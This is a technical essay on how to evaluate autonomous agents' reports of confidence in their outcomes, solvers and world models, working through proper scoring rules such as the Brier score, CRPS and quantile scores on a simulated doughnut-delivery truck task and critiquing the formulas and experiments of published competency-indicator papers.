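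The main drawback is that runs with large margins dominate the average. In the doughnut problem, a truck that arrives after eight steps ends with 200 points, and one that the gang catches after eight steps ends with −1,800. If the standard is zero, the capture has nine times the weight of the arrival. The average score will therefore be noisy when captures are rare, and it depends on reward values that the designers call arbitrary. The evaluator also has to record the size of every margin, whereas an ordinary Brier score needs only a record of successes and failures.

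### Quantities that need a companion

Some well-defined quantities have no strictly consistent scoring function. Gneiting gives a necessary condition, due to Kent Osband: if two distributions share the same value of the quantity, every mixture of them must share it too.

Variance fails this test. A route that always takes 40 minutes has zero variance, and so does a route that always takes 60, but if a coin toss decides which route the truck takes, the variance is 100. So no scoring function can test a report that gives only a variance.

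The problem disappears if the agent also reports its mean, which is needed to score its uncertainty properly. scoringrules describes the Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ, for an outcome y and a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its expected value is lowest when both the mean and the standard deviation are right.

Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance, is the average result in the worst tail, for example the mean duration of the slowest tenth of runs. A designer might well choose it for a dispatcher who worries about rare disasters, but Gneiting proves that no scoring function is strictly consistent for it either. The statisticians Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later showed that evaluators can score it jointly with the quantile at which the tail begins.

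### Ordered classes of outcome

Many tasks end in one of several ordered classes. A truck may be captured, arrive late or arrive on time. For such cases the framework has a discrete version of the margin index, which counts steps between classes instead of points. If z is the number of a class, z* the lowest acceptable class and P(z) the forecast probability of class z, the index starts from the ratio

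dUPM/dLPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) / Σ (z* − z) P(z),

where the upper sum runs over the acceptable classes and the lower sum over the rest. The extra one in the upper sum gives a result that only just meets the standard a weight of one instead of zero.

Suppose the forecast is 0.1 for capture, 0.6 for late and 0.3 for on time, and the dispatcher accepts anything but capture. The upper sum is 0.6 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.2, and the lower sum is 0.1. Their ratio is 12, which converts to an index of 12/13, or 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to the probability of meeting the standard, which is 0.9. The gap is wider if the forecast is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the same outcomes, because the index is then 0.69 and the probability is 0.6.

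Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, report a confidence of this family either as a raw value between 0 and 1 or as a label such as "highly likely". Either format is easy to read as a probability. That reading is correct when there are only two classes, because every run then counts one step and the ratio reduces to the odds of success, but it is generally wrong with three or more.

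Israelsen and colleagues say that earlier work used the Brier score to evaluate indicators based on this ratio. That is sound if the evaluators scored the probability of reaching an acceptable class, which the same simulations supply, but not if they scored the index itself on a task with three or more classes. The scoring function above can test the index directly if the number of steps, counted as in the ratio, replaces |z − z*|.

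The evaluator can also score the class probabilities and leave the index aside. The Brier score extends to several classes by adding the squared errors for each, and the logarithmic score becomes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred. Neither depends on the order of the classes. The ranked probability score does. Let Cⱼ be the forecast probability of class j or worse, and let oⱼ be 1 if the result is class j or worse and 0 otherwise. Then

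RPS = Σ (Cⱼ − oⱼ)²,

with the sum over all classes. For the truck, this adds the Brier score for the question "Was it captured?" to the Brier score for "Was it captured or late?"

The three rules can disagree about the same run. Here the truck arrived on time.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Captured, late, on time | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.50 | 0.65 |
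| Multi-class Brier score | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Both forecasts gave 0.3 to the class that occurred, so their logarithmic scores are equal. A put most of the remaining probability on late arrival, one step away from what happened, so its ranked score is lower. The multi-class Brier score treats late arrival and capture as equally wrong, and it is higher for A because A's error is concentrated on a single class.

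All three rules are strictly proper, so if either forecast were exactly right, all three would give it the better average score over many runs. If A were the true distribution, it would beat B on average by 0.09 on the ranked score, 0.18 on the Brier score and 0.28 on the logarithmic score. Real forecasts are never exactly right, so the choice of rule decides which errors count for more. The ranked score suits a dispatcher who would much rather have late doughnuts than stolen ones. Causes of failure, such as a flat tyre or a wrong address, have no order, so the Brier and logarithmic scores fit them better.

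### Forecasts of a number

The result of a task may also be a number, such as the time to reach a goal. Acharya and colleagues mention time to success as one outcome that can be obtained from their simulated trajectories. An agent that simulates runs therefore already has a forecast distribution for the arrival time, and reducing it to "on time" or "late" discards most of the information in that distribution.

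The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a result of x or less, scoringrules defines it as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result is x or less and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the truck arrive within x minutes?" The second expression is easier to use with simulated runs.

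Suppose four simulated runs take 40, 50, 60 and 90 minutes, and the real run takes 55. The simulated times differ from 55 by 15 minutes on average. Two times drawn at random from the four, with repeats allowed, differ by 20 minutes on average. Subtracting half of that, 10, from 15 gives a CRPS of 5 minutes. Without the subtraction, the rule would not be proper, because the best report would always be a single time. If the agent reports a single time, the subtracted term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

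The logarithmic score for a continuous quantity is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value. A list of simulated times has no density until someone fits a curve to it, so the score depends partly on the curve. The score also ignores distance, so probability placed one minute from the result counts for no more than probability placed an hour away. CRPS avoids both problems, so it is the more natural choice for an agent that forecasts by simulation.

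A dispatcher may care only about how far the truck runs past a 60-minute deadline. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared term inside the integral by a weight w(x), which here is 1 above 60 minutes and 0 below. This gives the same score as raising all simulated and real times below 60 to exactly 60 and then computing the ordinary CRPS. The simulated times become 60, 60, 60 and 90, the real time becomes 60, and the score is 1.9 minutes. So 1.9 of the original 5 minutes came from forecasting serious lateness for a truck that arrived on time.

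The weight applies to thresholds, not to runs. Scoring only the runs that turned out late would make an agent that always forecast a long delay look best, which is the distortion that Gneiting's theorem on weights describes.

### Quantiles, intervals and several numbers at once

Sometimes a single quantile is all a dispatcher needs. "Nine runs in ten take less than 70 minutes" is enough to set a delivery promise. For a report x of the quantile at level α, the quantile score is

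(1{y ≤ x} − α)(x − y).

At level 0.9, the score is a penalty of 0.1 for each minute the run finishes under the reported time and 0.9 for each minute it goes over. If the agent reports 70 minutes, a run of 60 minutes scores 1 and a run of 80 minutes scores 9. Raising the reported time slightly adds 0.1 per minute to the penalty on runs that finish under it and removes 0.9 per minute from the penalty on runs that go over. These effects balance when nine runs in ten finish under the reported time, which makes it the 0.9 quantile the agent was asked for. At level 0.5, the score is half the absolute error, which is consistent with using absolute error to score medians.

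An interval is a pair of quantiles. An agent that reports a central 80 per cent interval claims that one result in ten will fall below the lower end l and one in ten above the upper end u. With α now standing for the share of results outside the interval, here 0.2, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and simply u − l if the result falls inside. For an interval from 40 to 70 minutes, a run of 55 minutes scores 30. A run of 75 minutes scores 30 plus ten times the 5-minute miss, or 80. Wide intervals are therefore costly on every run, and narrow ones on the runs that escape them.

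Some tasks have several results that depend on one another. A fast trip may drain the battery, for example. The energy score extends CRPS to this case by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between points:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Suppose a drone's flight takes 40 minutes and ends with 20 per cent of the battery left. One agent forecast either 40 minutes with 20 per cent left or 60 minutes with 40 per cent left, at equal odds. Another forecast either 40 minutes with 40 per cent left or 60 minutes with 20 per cent left, also at equal odds. Separate CRPS values for time and battery are the same for both agents, because their forecasts for each quantity alone are identical. Only the first agent's forecast reflected that faster flights use more power. The energy score, where lower is better, is 7.1 for the first agent and 12.9 for the second.

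The energy score combines quantities measured in different units, so the evaluator has to decide how many minutes count as much as one percentage point of battery. The score reflects both errors in the individual quantities and errors in how they relate. An evaluator who cares mainly about how they relate can use the variogram score, which compares the forecast and observed differences between pairs of quantities.

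### What other accuracy measures add

Evaluators often report measures that are not proper scoring rules. These can show what is wrong with a forecast more clearly than a single average score, but they are a poor basis for choosing between agents.

Expected calibration error is the most common measure of calibration. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is easy to read but doesn't measure resolution. In the earlier example of 100 deliveries, the error is 0.10 for the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 and zero for the constant forecast of 0.5, so the constant forecast scores better even though it is uninformative.

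The result also depends on the width of the bins. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin, while narrow bins hold so few runs that gaps appear by chance. With ten runs in a bin and a true success rate of one half, even a perfectly calibrated agent would show an average gap of 0.12.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect when they are all too high. An evaluator can therefore apply it to a margin index, a set of verbal labels or any other score without first converting the values to probabilities.

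Conlon and colleagues provide similar evidence from a simulated robot crossing a grid of craters and dust zones. In one condition, obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30. In the other, they were present at the start, disappeared at step 10 and returned at step 30. Over 100 runs of each, the robot's confidence differed significantly between the conditions at the start and after both changes. This shows that the reports moved in the right direction, but not whether a particular value, such as 0.6, was accurate. Direction is enough for some uses. In another of their experiments, the robot headed for whichever of three goals had the highest confidence. When the map changed during the run, robots that reassessed their confidence made significantly more deliveries than robots that assessed it only once.

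Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the reported intervals. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) use conformal prediction to give reward forecasts the intended coverage. They imagine an "autonomy contract" under which a system works alone but must alert its user when the probability of reaching a target falls below some level, such as 0.99.

They tested the method on battles in the game StarCraft 2 and on a simulated river network with invasive trees. In each, they collected 10,000 episodes under a fixed policy. They used 2,500 to train a model that forecasts the distribution of the final total reward from the current state, 2,500 to correct the model, and 5,000 for testing. The correction uses the position of each actual result within its forecast distribution. If 40 per cent of the results fell below the model's 30 per cent quantile, the method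 relabels that point as the 40 per cent quantile in new forecasts.

Intervals meant to cover 80 per cent of results covered 80.32 per cent in the game and 79.89 per cent in the river network, averaged over five random divisions of the data. Guyer and Dietterich prove that such intervals have at least the stated coverage, even with a finite sample and a poor underlying model. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so the intervals could be too narrow in hard battles and too wide in easy ones. An agent could even reach 80 per cent coverage by reporting "between zero minutes and forever" four times out of five and an impossible interval on the fifth, though the interval score would penalise this heavily.

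The proof also assumes that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Separate episodes of the same task may satisfy this, but successive steps of one long run usually do not. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) addresses the second case and gives asymptotic guarantees, which hold in the limit as the record grows.

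Guyer and Dietterich also used the method in reverse, to forecast the probability that the final reward would land in a target range. With 30 bins, the calibration error was 0.013 for the game and 0.004 for the river network. However, they chose the target range to contain 80 per cent of the test episodes, so a constant forecast of 0.8 would also have had a calibration error close to zero. Their plots show forecasts for individual episodes moving towards 0 or 1 as the end approaches, so the method did distinguish between cases, but Guyer and Dietterich report no proper score to measure how well. The constant forecast's Brier score of 0.16 would have been a natural benchmark. They also left the comparison with the uncorrected model to future work.

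An alarm set at 0.99 depends entirely on the forecasts near that level, and an average over all forecasts can hide a fault there. A Murphy curve avoids this by plotting the average penalty separately for each threshold c, for a dispatcher who sends the truck only when the forecast exceeds c. The penalties are the same as in Schervish's result.

For the two agents that always forecast 0.9999 and 0.95 when 99 runs in 100 succeed, the curves coincide below a threshold of 0.95, because a dispatcher would send every truck on either forecast. The first agent has the lower penalty between 0.95 and 0.99, and the second between 0.99 and 0.9999. A dispatcher with a threshold of 0.97 should therefore use the first agent, and one with a threshold of 0.995 the second. The Brier and logarithmic scores ranked these agents differently because the curves cross. If one curve lay below the other at every threshold,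 no proper rule for yes/no events could rank the agents the other way. Crossing curves don't establish which agent is better overall, and with few runs the crossings may be due to chance. The curves also don't show whether a high penalty comes from poor calibration or poor resolution.

### Matching the rule to the report

| What the agent reports | Suitable rule | What the evaluator must record |
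|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Brier or logarithmic score | Whether the run met the standard |
| Probabilities for unordered classes | Multi-class Brier or logarithmic score | The class that occurred |
| Probabilities for ordered classes | Ranked probability score | The class that occurred |
| Distribution over one number | CRPS, or its threshold-weighted form if one region matters most | The number |
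| Joint distribution over several numbers | Energy score | All the numbers from the same run |
| Mean | Squared error | The number |
| Median or other quantile | Quantile score | The number |
| Central interval | Interval score | The number |
| Mean and standard deviation together | Dawid–Sebastiani score | The number |
| Margin index | Margin × (report − sign)² | The signed margin from the standard |
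| Ordered-class index, on the scale from −1 to 1 | The same, with steps between classes as the margin | The class that occurred |
| Variance or tail average alone | None; ask for the mean or the matching quantile as well | The number |
| Verbal label or undefined index | None directly; score the forecast beneath it, or map it to a probability on separate data | Whatever the forecast or the map requires |

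## What data would test an agent's confidence in its solver?

An evaluator can collect ground truth for the solver indicator by comparing the agent's solver with another solver, which is also how Israelsen and colleagues compute the indicator. A finished delivery is not ground truth, because a bad plan can succeed by luck.

### How the agent computes the indicator

The framework uses a trusted solver, a slower algorithm with more computing time or memory, as the standard for judging the agent's own "candidate" solver. The best possible policy for the task would be the ideal reference, but an agent that could find it would not need an approximate solver.

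Their policies may be hard to compare directly. Value iteration assigns an action to every state, while Monte Carlo tree search covers only states that the truck could soon reach. Wider coverage isn't better in itself, because value iteration that stops too early covers every state badly. But any policy produces total rewards in simulation, so the framework compares those:

1. The designer runs the trusted solver on a set of training tasks, simulates each resulting policy many times and records the total rewards.
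2. The designer trains a surrogate, a statistical model that forecasts the trusted solver's reward distribution on a new task from a few features, such as the number of intersections.
3. On the new task, the agent runs only the candidate solver and simulates its policy to get a second reward distribution.
4. The agent converts the difference between the two distributions into a number from 0 to 2.

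A value of 1 means the candidate is about as good as the trusted solver on this task. Values near 2 mean it is much better, and values near 0 mean it is much worse.

The surrogate is modelled on empirical hardness models, which use a problem's features to predict how long an algorithm will take on it. Anyone can check such a prediction by timing the algorithm, but there is no equally direct way to check the quality of a plan.

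Step 4 uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The framework usually treats both reward distributions as normal, with means μ_T and μ_C and standard deviations σ_T and σ_C for the trusted and candidate solvers. Then

H² = 1 − √(2σ_Tσ_C / (σ_T² + σ_C²)) · exp(−(μ_T − μ_C)² / (4(σ_T² + σ_C²))).

This distance has no sign, so it cannot show which solver is better. It also ignores scale. Two solvers that earn almost exactly 1 and 2 points have a distance near 1, even if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000. The framework therefore adds a sign and a factor f, which is the gap between the means as a fraction of the range of rewards in the training data:

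M = sign(μ_C − μ_T) · √f · H, with f = |μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L), and

I_S = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M)).

Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the training data.

### Errors in the printed formulas

These formulas differ from the published ones in two places. The 2025 paper defines the mean difference as trusted minus candidate, which would give a better candidate a value below 1 and contradict the paper's explanation of the scale. The 2019 paper by Israelsen and colleagues subtracts trusted from candidate, which matches that explanation. But it omits the absolute value in f, so its formula requires the square root of a negative number whenever the candidate is worse.

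Both papers also divide M by 5, where the version above multiplies by 5. Multiplying makes the index level off at around M = ±1, where it gives 0.01 and 1.99. The papers state that dividing does this, but dividing has the opposite effect and gives 0.90 and 1.10 at those points.

The papers' toy example supports multiplication. It gives an index of 0.667 for a candidate whose mean reward is somewhat lower than the trusted solver's. Since H cannot exceed 1, division by 5 could produce that value only if the gap between the means were about twelve times the whole reward range. With multiplication, a gap of about 2 per cent of the range is enough.

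Suppose the trusted solver averages 500 points and the candidate averages 100, both with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the reward range is 4,000. Then f is 0.1, H is 0.14 and M is −0.044. The corrected index is 0.89, which means the candidate is slightly worse than the trusted solver. The formula as printed in 2025 gives 1.004, which would make the candidate very slightly better.

Oddly, even the corrected index equals 1 whenever the means are equal, however much the distributions differ otherwise, and it can rise when the candidate becomes more erratic. If the trusted solver averages 500 and the candidate 600, the index is 1.01 when both have a standard deviation of 1,000, but 1.19 if the candidate's rises to 3,000. The larger spread increases the distance between the distributions, and the formula counts that distance in favor of whichever solver has the higher mean.

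No scoring function can be strictly consistent for the index alone, for the same reason that none can be for variance. Such a function can exist only if mixing two distributions with the same index always gives a distribution with that index. With the same means, a candidate with a standard deviation of 500 and one with 2,000 both have an index of 1.13 (to two decimals), but an equal mixture of the two has a standard deviation of 1,458 and an index of 1.07. The evaluator therefore has to score the forecasts from which the agent computes the index.

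### What the published experiments checked

Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections for the training tasks. They removed 159 because the roads were too dense for people to understand easily, or because the truck started next to its goal or the gang. The surrogate for the remaining 341 was two small neural networks, one for the mean reward and one for the reward's spread. Each had two inputs, the number of intersections and the probability that the truck goes where it steers.

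The group then varied the candidate's search depth, the number of steps it looks ahead, and some features of the task.

| Intersections | What varied | Trusted solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Depth, from 1 to 10 | Depth 9, simulated directly | Depths 6 to 10 were about equal to the trusted solver; depths 1 to 3 were much worse |
| 45 | Depth, from 1 to 28 in steps of 3 | Depth 25, simulated directly | Only depths 22 and 28 were comparable; depth 1 had an index of 0.83 |
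| 13 | Steering reliability | Depth 8, forecast by a surrogate | Depth 3 was slightly better at a reliability of 0.25 and slightly worse at 0.75; depth 1 was worse at both |
| 13 | Steering reliability and a search setting | Depth 8, forecast by a surrogate | Depth 3 was slightly worse at both points examined; depth 1 was slightly better at one and moderately worse at the other |

These experiments show that the index mostly moves in the expected direction, but they do not test its accuracy. In the two depth experiments, the group simulated both solvers and applied the formula to the results, so it made no forecast that could be wrong. One result also went against the expected pattern, because looking one step ahead worked better on the larger network than looking several steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers with intermediate depths detect enough danger to loiter, which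 loses them points. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The surrogate experiments did involve forecasts, but the group reports no check on them. When the depth-3 solver appears slightly better than the depth-8 solver, it may really be better on that task, or the surrogate may have underestimated the depth-8 solver. Running the depth-8 solver on the same 13-intersection network would have shown which explanation was right.

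It is also unclear which surrogate these experiments used. The paper's appendix describes one trained on a depth-3 trusted solver that lost 200 points per step, but the settings listed for the experiments are a depth-8 trusted solver and a loss of 100 points. Unless the group trained another surrogate, the agent compared its solver with the wrong reference.

There is little evidence that the surrogate learned anything useful. Its errors on training and validation data were similar, which suggests that it did not just memorize the training networks. But a surrogate that forecast the same average reward for every network would also have similar errors on both sets. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the error looks rather high and attribute this mainly to the randomness of the runs.

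Another problem is that the surrogate's inputs omit where the gang starts and how far away the goal is, although the group considers such features likely to matter. Two networks with 13 intersections and the same steering reliability get the same forecast, even if the truck is trapped in one and has a clear road in the other. Even a perfect solver would have a low index on the network where the truck is trapped, so the index would partly measure the network's difficulty, which it was supposed to separate from the solver's quality.

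More encouragingly, when the group plotted a single run on each of the 341 networks against the solver and outcome indicators, successes were more common where both were high. The group had settled both formulas before making the plot, so they did not tune the formulas to fit it. But the outcome indicator alone might explain the pattern.

### Testing the surrogate with the trusted solver's rewards

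The simplest test of the surrogate is to run the trusted solver on tasks not used in training and compare its rewards with the surrogate's forecasts. CRPS, which scores a forecast distribution over a number, suits this test because it needs only one observed reward per task. A designer with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over many networks. The average score needs a benchmark, such as a forecast that gives every task the same distribution, that of all the rewards in the training data. A surrogate that cannot beat this benchmark has learned nothing useful from the features of the task.

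This test takes little extra work, because the designer already has to run the trusted solver to train the surrogate. Setting aside a fifth of the 341 networks would have provided 68 test cases but left fewer for training.

CRPS would also show whether the normal distribution is a good enough approximation. Delivery rewards often fall into two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures, and Israelsen and colleagues concede that a normal distribution can fit such rewards poorly. Suppose the trusted solver earns 1,500 points with probability 0.45 and loses 2,500 with probability 0.55. The mean is −700 and the standard deviation is 1,990. A normal forecast with those values gives a 38 per cent chance of a reward between −1,500 and 500, although no run earns a reward in that range.

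| Forecast | Expected CRPS, in points |
|---|---|
| The true two-point distribution | 990 |
| Normal, with the correct mean and standard deviation | 1,197 |
| Normal, with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 199 | 1,868 |

The normal forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation is 21 per cent worse than the true distribution. The Dawid–Sebastiani score would be the same for both, because it uses only the mean and standard deviation of each forecast.

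The last row illustrates how easy it is to confuse standard deviation with standard error. In the 2019 paper, the surrogate forecasts the standard deviation of the rewards, but the 2025 paper refers to the standard error. Standard error usually means the uncertainty in an average, which for 100 runs is a tenth of the standard deviation. A surrogate trained on standard errors could forecast every mean correctly and still greatly underestimate how much the rewards vary.

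A good score against this ground truth shows that the surrogate can forecast the trusted solver, but not that the candidate is good. A surrogate that accurately forecast a terrible trusted solver would also score well.

### Running both solvers on the same task

An evaluator can test the comparison itself by running both solvers on each held-out task and recording whether the candidate does at least as well as the other. The agent forecasts the probability that it will, and the evaluator grades the forecast with the Brier score. The agent can estimate this probability by repeatedly drawing a reward from each of its two distributions and calculating the fraction of draws in which the candidate's reward is at least as high. It cannot use the index as the probability.

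With one run per solver, the label depends heavily on luck. Suppose the two solvers are identical, with the two-point rewards above. In independent runs they tie about half the time and the candidate scores higher in another quarter, so the correct forecast is 0.75. If the evaluator replays the same random events for both, including the gang's moves, the solvers always tie and the correct forecast is 1. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to pair the runs before asking for the forecast.

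Comparing the solvers' average rewards gives a more informative label. If each solver completes 1,000 runs on a task, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 89 points for rewards with this spread, so gaps of less than about 180 points remain uncertain. A dispatcher willing to accept a small loss for faster planning could count the candidate as good enough if its average is within, say, 200 points of the trusted solver's.

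The agent then needs to estimate the uncertainty in the surrogate's estimate of the trusted solver's mean. Suppose the candidate's simulated mean is 400, and the surrogate estimates the trusted solver's mean at 500, with a standard deviation of 200. The probability that the candidate is at least as good is then 0.31. If the surrogate gave only the estimate of 500, the agent would forecast a probability of zero. The 2019 paper recommends that the surrogate output its uncertainty, and the 2025 paper mentions Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks as models that could do so.

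This test takes a lot of compute. With 200 tasks and 1,000 runs per solver on each task, it needs 400,000 runs, half of them with the slow solver. Tree search plans again at every step, so each of its runs includes many searches. Labels from single runs take much less compute, but they are noisier, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

A "yes" label means only that the candidate matched the trusted solver, so more runs cannot make up for a poor trusted solver. The 2019 paper states that the trusted solver "may be optimal, or it may be abysmal". The 2025 paper calls for a fairly good one and suggests treating an index above 1 as a sign that it is underperforming. But this check fails if both solvers are equally bad, because the index is then close to 1. That could happen if a designer chose the depth-9 solver for its good results on 13 intersections in the depth experiments, then used it as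 the trusted solver on 45, where solvers of depth 7 and 10 did very badly.

### Measuring the loss against the exact optimum

In a small enough problem, value iteration can find the best policy, and the evaluator can calculate how much reward the candidate loses on average by not following it. If both policies are fixed, the evaluator can compute their expected rewards directly from the model, without simulated runs, so the loss has no sampling error. The loss also doesn't depend on the choice of a trusted solver.

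The agent could forecast the loss as a distribution, which the evaluator would grade with CRPS. It could instead forecast the probability that the loss is below a stated tolerance, which the evaluator would grade with the Brier score. For example, it might give a 90 per cent chance that its plan is within 100 points of the best available.

The problems in the published experiments were probably small enough to solve optimally. If the state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang, a network with 13 intersections has 169 states and one with 45 has 2,025. Value iteration can easily handle that many, so the researchers could have measured how far each search depth fell short of the optimum.

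The evaluator has to judge both policies by the same total reward. Planning algorithms commonly discount later rewards, but the solver indicator compares undiscounted ones. The 13-intersection depth experiment used a discount factor of 0.90 per step, so a goal worth 2,000 points counts for only about 700 if it is ten steps away. Israelsen and colleagues note that the index cannot exceed 1 if the trusted solver is optimal, but that holds only if the solver maximizes the undiscounted total. A policy that is optimal with discounting can earn a lower undiscounted total than another policy.

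The main weakness is that the exact optimum is available only for small networks, where the agent least needs an approximate solver. Good forecasts on small networks are weak evidence about large ones, because a search depth that is enough for a small network may be far too shallow for a large one. An evaluator can look for a trend by scoring forecasts on increasingly large networks, but beyond the largest that value iteration can handle, the trusted solver is again the only reference.

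The same measurement is more urgent when a language model writes the solver. *OptiHive* (2025) covers systems that use a language model to turn a description of an optimization problem into a working solver. Some of the generated programs fail to run, which is easy to detect. Others run normally but use the wrong algorithm or return poor solutions, and no deterministic check can catch them. The paper attributes existing systems' difficulty in judging solution quality to overconfident self-assessment, and it models the quality of the generated solvers statistically instead. To measure the overconfidence, each system could forecast the chance that its solver will come within a stated distance of the optimum, and the solver could then be run on problems with known optima.

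### Finding the faulty component by substitution

An agent can forecast outcomes accurately even when its solver is bad. When the solver ran out of time in the earlier case, the outcome indicator was correctly at −1, and a forecast of certain failure would have had a perfect Brier score.

The evaluator can find the cause by replacing the solver and leaving everything else unchanged. In that case, the road network offered several escape routes, and the outcome indicator was high when an optimal policy replaced the unfinished one, so the unfinished policy had caused the failure. On another of the group's networks, even the optimal policy could not avoid capture, so no change of solver would have helped. If the evaluator has no optimal policy, only a trusted solver, and that solver also fails, the cause remains uncertain because the trusted solver may be poor too.

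Substitution can also produce ground truth for a forecast that a dispatcher could act on. Before a run, the agent could state the probability that ten times more search would raise its success rate above one half. The evaluator would then allow the extra search and record whether the success rate exceeds one half.

Replacing one component at a time can mislead when two are faulty. Suppose an evaluator lets the agent plan with different combinations of solver and world model, and measures success in the same separate test environment each time:

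| | Agent's model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's solver | 10% | 20% |
| Trusted solver | 15% | 80% |

Replacing both the solver and the model gains 70 percentage points, while replacing the solver alone gains 5 and replacing the model alone gains 10. The better solver helps little while it plans with a faulty model, and the original solver can make little use of the better model. The gain from the trusted solver is therefore 5 points if the evaluator replaces the solver first and 60 if the model comes first. Averaging over both orders attributes 32.5 points to the solver and 37.5 to the model, but the evaluator needs results for all four combinations to calculate this. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, so an agent with five replaceable parts would require results for 32.

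## What data would test an agent's confidence in its model of the world?

A log of the truck's past moves is ground truth for the forecasts of the agent's model. It records where the truck ended up after each move, and the model assigned a probability to that outcome beforehand. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a better model of the world, which is rarely available.

The model indicator concerns a different claim, that the model as a whole matches reality well enough. No single move can make that claim true or false. Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable, then label each model, or each use of a model, as within or outside that limit.

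### Scoring the next state

Israelsen and colleagues propose recording each task as a trace of states, actions and rewards. If the model is a table of transition probabilities, the evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to each state that followed and takes the logarithmic score, −log T(s′ | s, a). The scores for a run sum to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole sequence of states, given the actions, so scoring one step at a time loses no information. The agent doesn't have to perform its task well, because the results of poor actions also test its model.

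The score can also show which part of the model is wrong. If the truck's steering and the gang's movements are independent given the present state, the score for the joint next state is the sum of a score for each. The separate scores might show that a model forecasts the steering well but the gang's movements badly.

Testing an agent's confidence in its model of the world requires a log that contains the states, and the roadside sensors give only partial information about the gang. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the Brier and logarithmic scores to an agent's beliefs about a hidden state, separately from the actions that follow, but somebody has to establish what the hidden state was. If nobody can, the evaluator can score forecasts of the next sensor reading, which tests the model of the gang and the model of the sensors together.

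Many models are simulators or neural networks that produce possible next states without giving their probabilities. Israelsen and colleagues call goodness-of-fit testing for such models an open challenge. An evaluator can still score them by starting the simulator from a logged state, sampling the result of the logged action many times, and comparing the samples with the real result. CRPS works for results that are a single number, and the energy score for results made up of several. With ten samples per action, the usual formula gives even a perfect simulator an expected score 10 per cent worse than the best attainable, so simulators being compared should get the same number of samples.

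These scores need a sensible measure of distance between states, which is hard to find for images or complicated game states. *One Life to Learn* (2025) also tests whether a model can pick out the true next state from a set of candidates. Its method did so 18.7 per cent of the time, 7.9 percentage points more often than an earlier method. This result depends on how plausible the false candidates are, and it doesn't test the model's probabilities. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) deals with probabilities in models that generate video, and discusses the Brier score and cross-entropy, another name for the logarithmic score.

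### When the model gives 0.7 and the truth is 0.6

Suppose the model gives every turn a 0.7 chance of going where the truck steers, and the true chance is 0.6. Its expected logarithmic score is 0.696 nats per move (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural). The true probability would score 0.673. The difference is the expected loss from the error:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

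This is small compared with the luck of individual moves, so the evaluator needs a long log. How long depends on the question.

| Question | What the log has to show | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is 0.7 wrong? | The true rate is below 0.7 | About 136 |
| Does a rival model that gives 0.6 score better? | The true rate is below 0.651 | About 570 |
| Is 0.7 within 0.05 of the truth? | The true rate is between 0.65 and 0.75 | About 720 |

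The first two rows assume a true rate of 0.6, and the third assumes exactly 0.7. All three allow a 5 per cent risk of a false conclusion (one-sided in the first two rows) and give an 80 per cent chance of reaching the right one.

The threshold of 0.651 in the second row is the success rate at which the two models score equally well on average. The first model's penalty is 0.288 nats larger than its rival's when a turn misses, and the rival's is 0.154 nats larger when a turn succeeds, so the rival is better only if the true rate is below 0.651. The true rate of 0.6 is 0.1 away from 0.7 but only about half that distance from 0.651, and halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of moves needed.

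The two questions can also have opposite answers. If the true rate were 0.66, a test on a long enough log would reject 0.7, but the model that gives 0.7 would still score slightly better than the one that gives 0.6. Switching to the 0.6 model because of the rejection would make the forecasts worse.

The third question is closest to the claim in the model indicator. Failing to reject 0.7 with a log of 50 moves doesn't answer it, because a test on so few moves would often miss a serious error. But with about 13,000 moves, the test would usually reject 0.7 even if the truth were 0.69, an error too small for most dispatchers to care about.

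### Goodness of fit and the surprise index

Israelsen and colleagues describe the competency standard for the model indicator as a threshold for goodness of fit. They ask for the probability that the agent's model generated the log. Standard tests instead give a p-value, which is the probability of a log at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is correct.

A p-value is a poor indicator because it depends on the length of the log as well as on the error. If 12 turns in 20 succeed, the one-sided p-value for the model that gives each turn a 0.7 chance of success is 0.23. If 300 in 500 succeed, it is about one in a million. An agent that reported the p-value as its confidence would report less and less confidence as it drove, although its model had become no worse.

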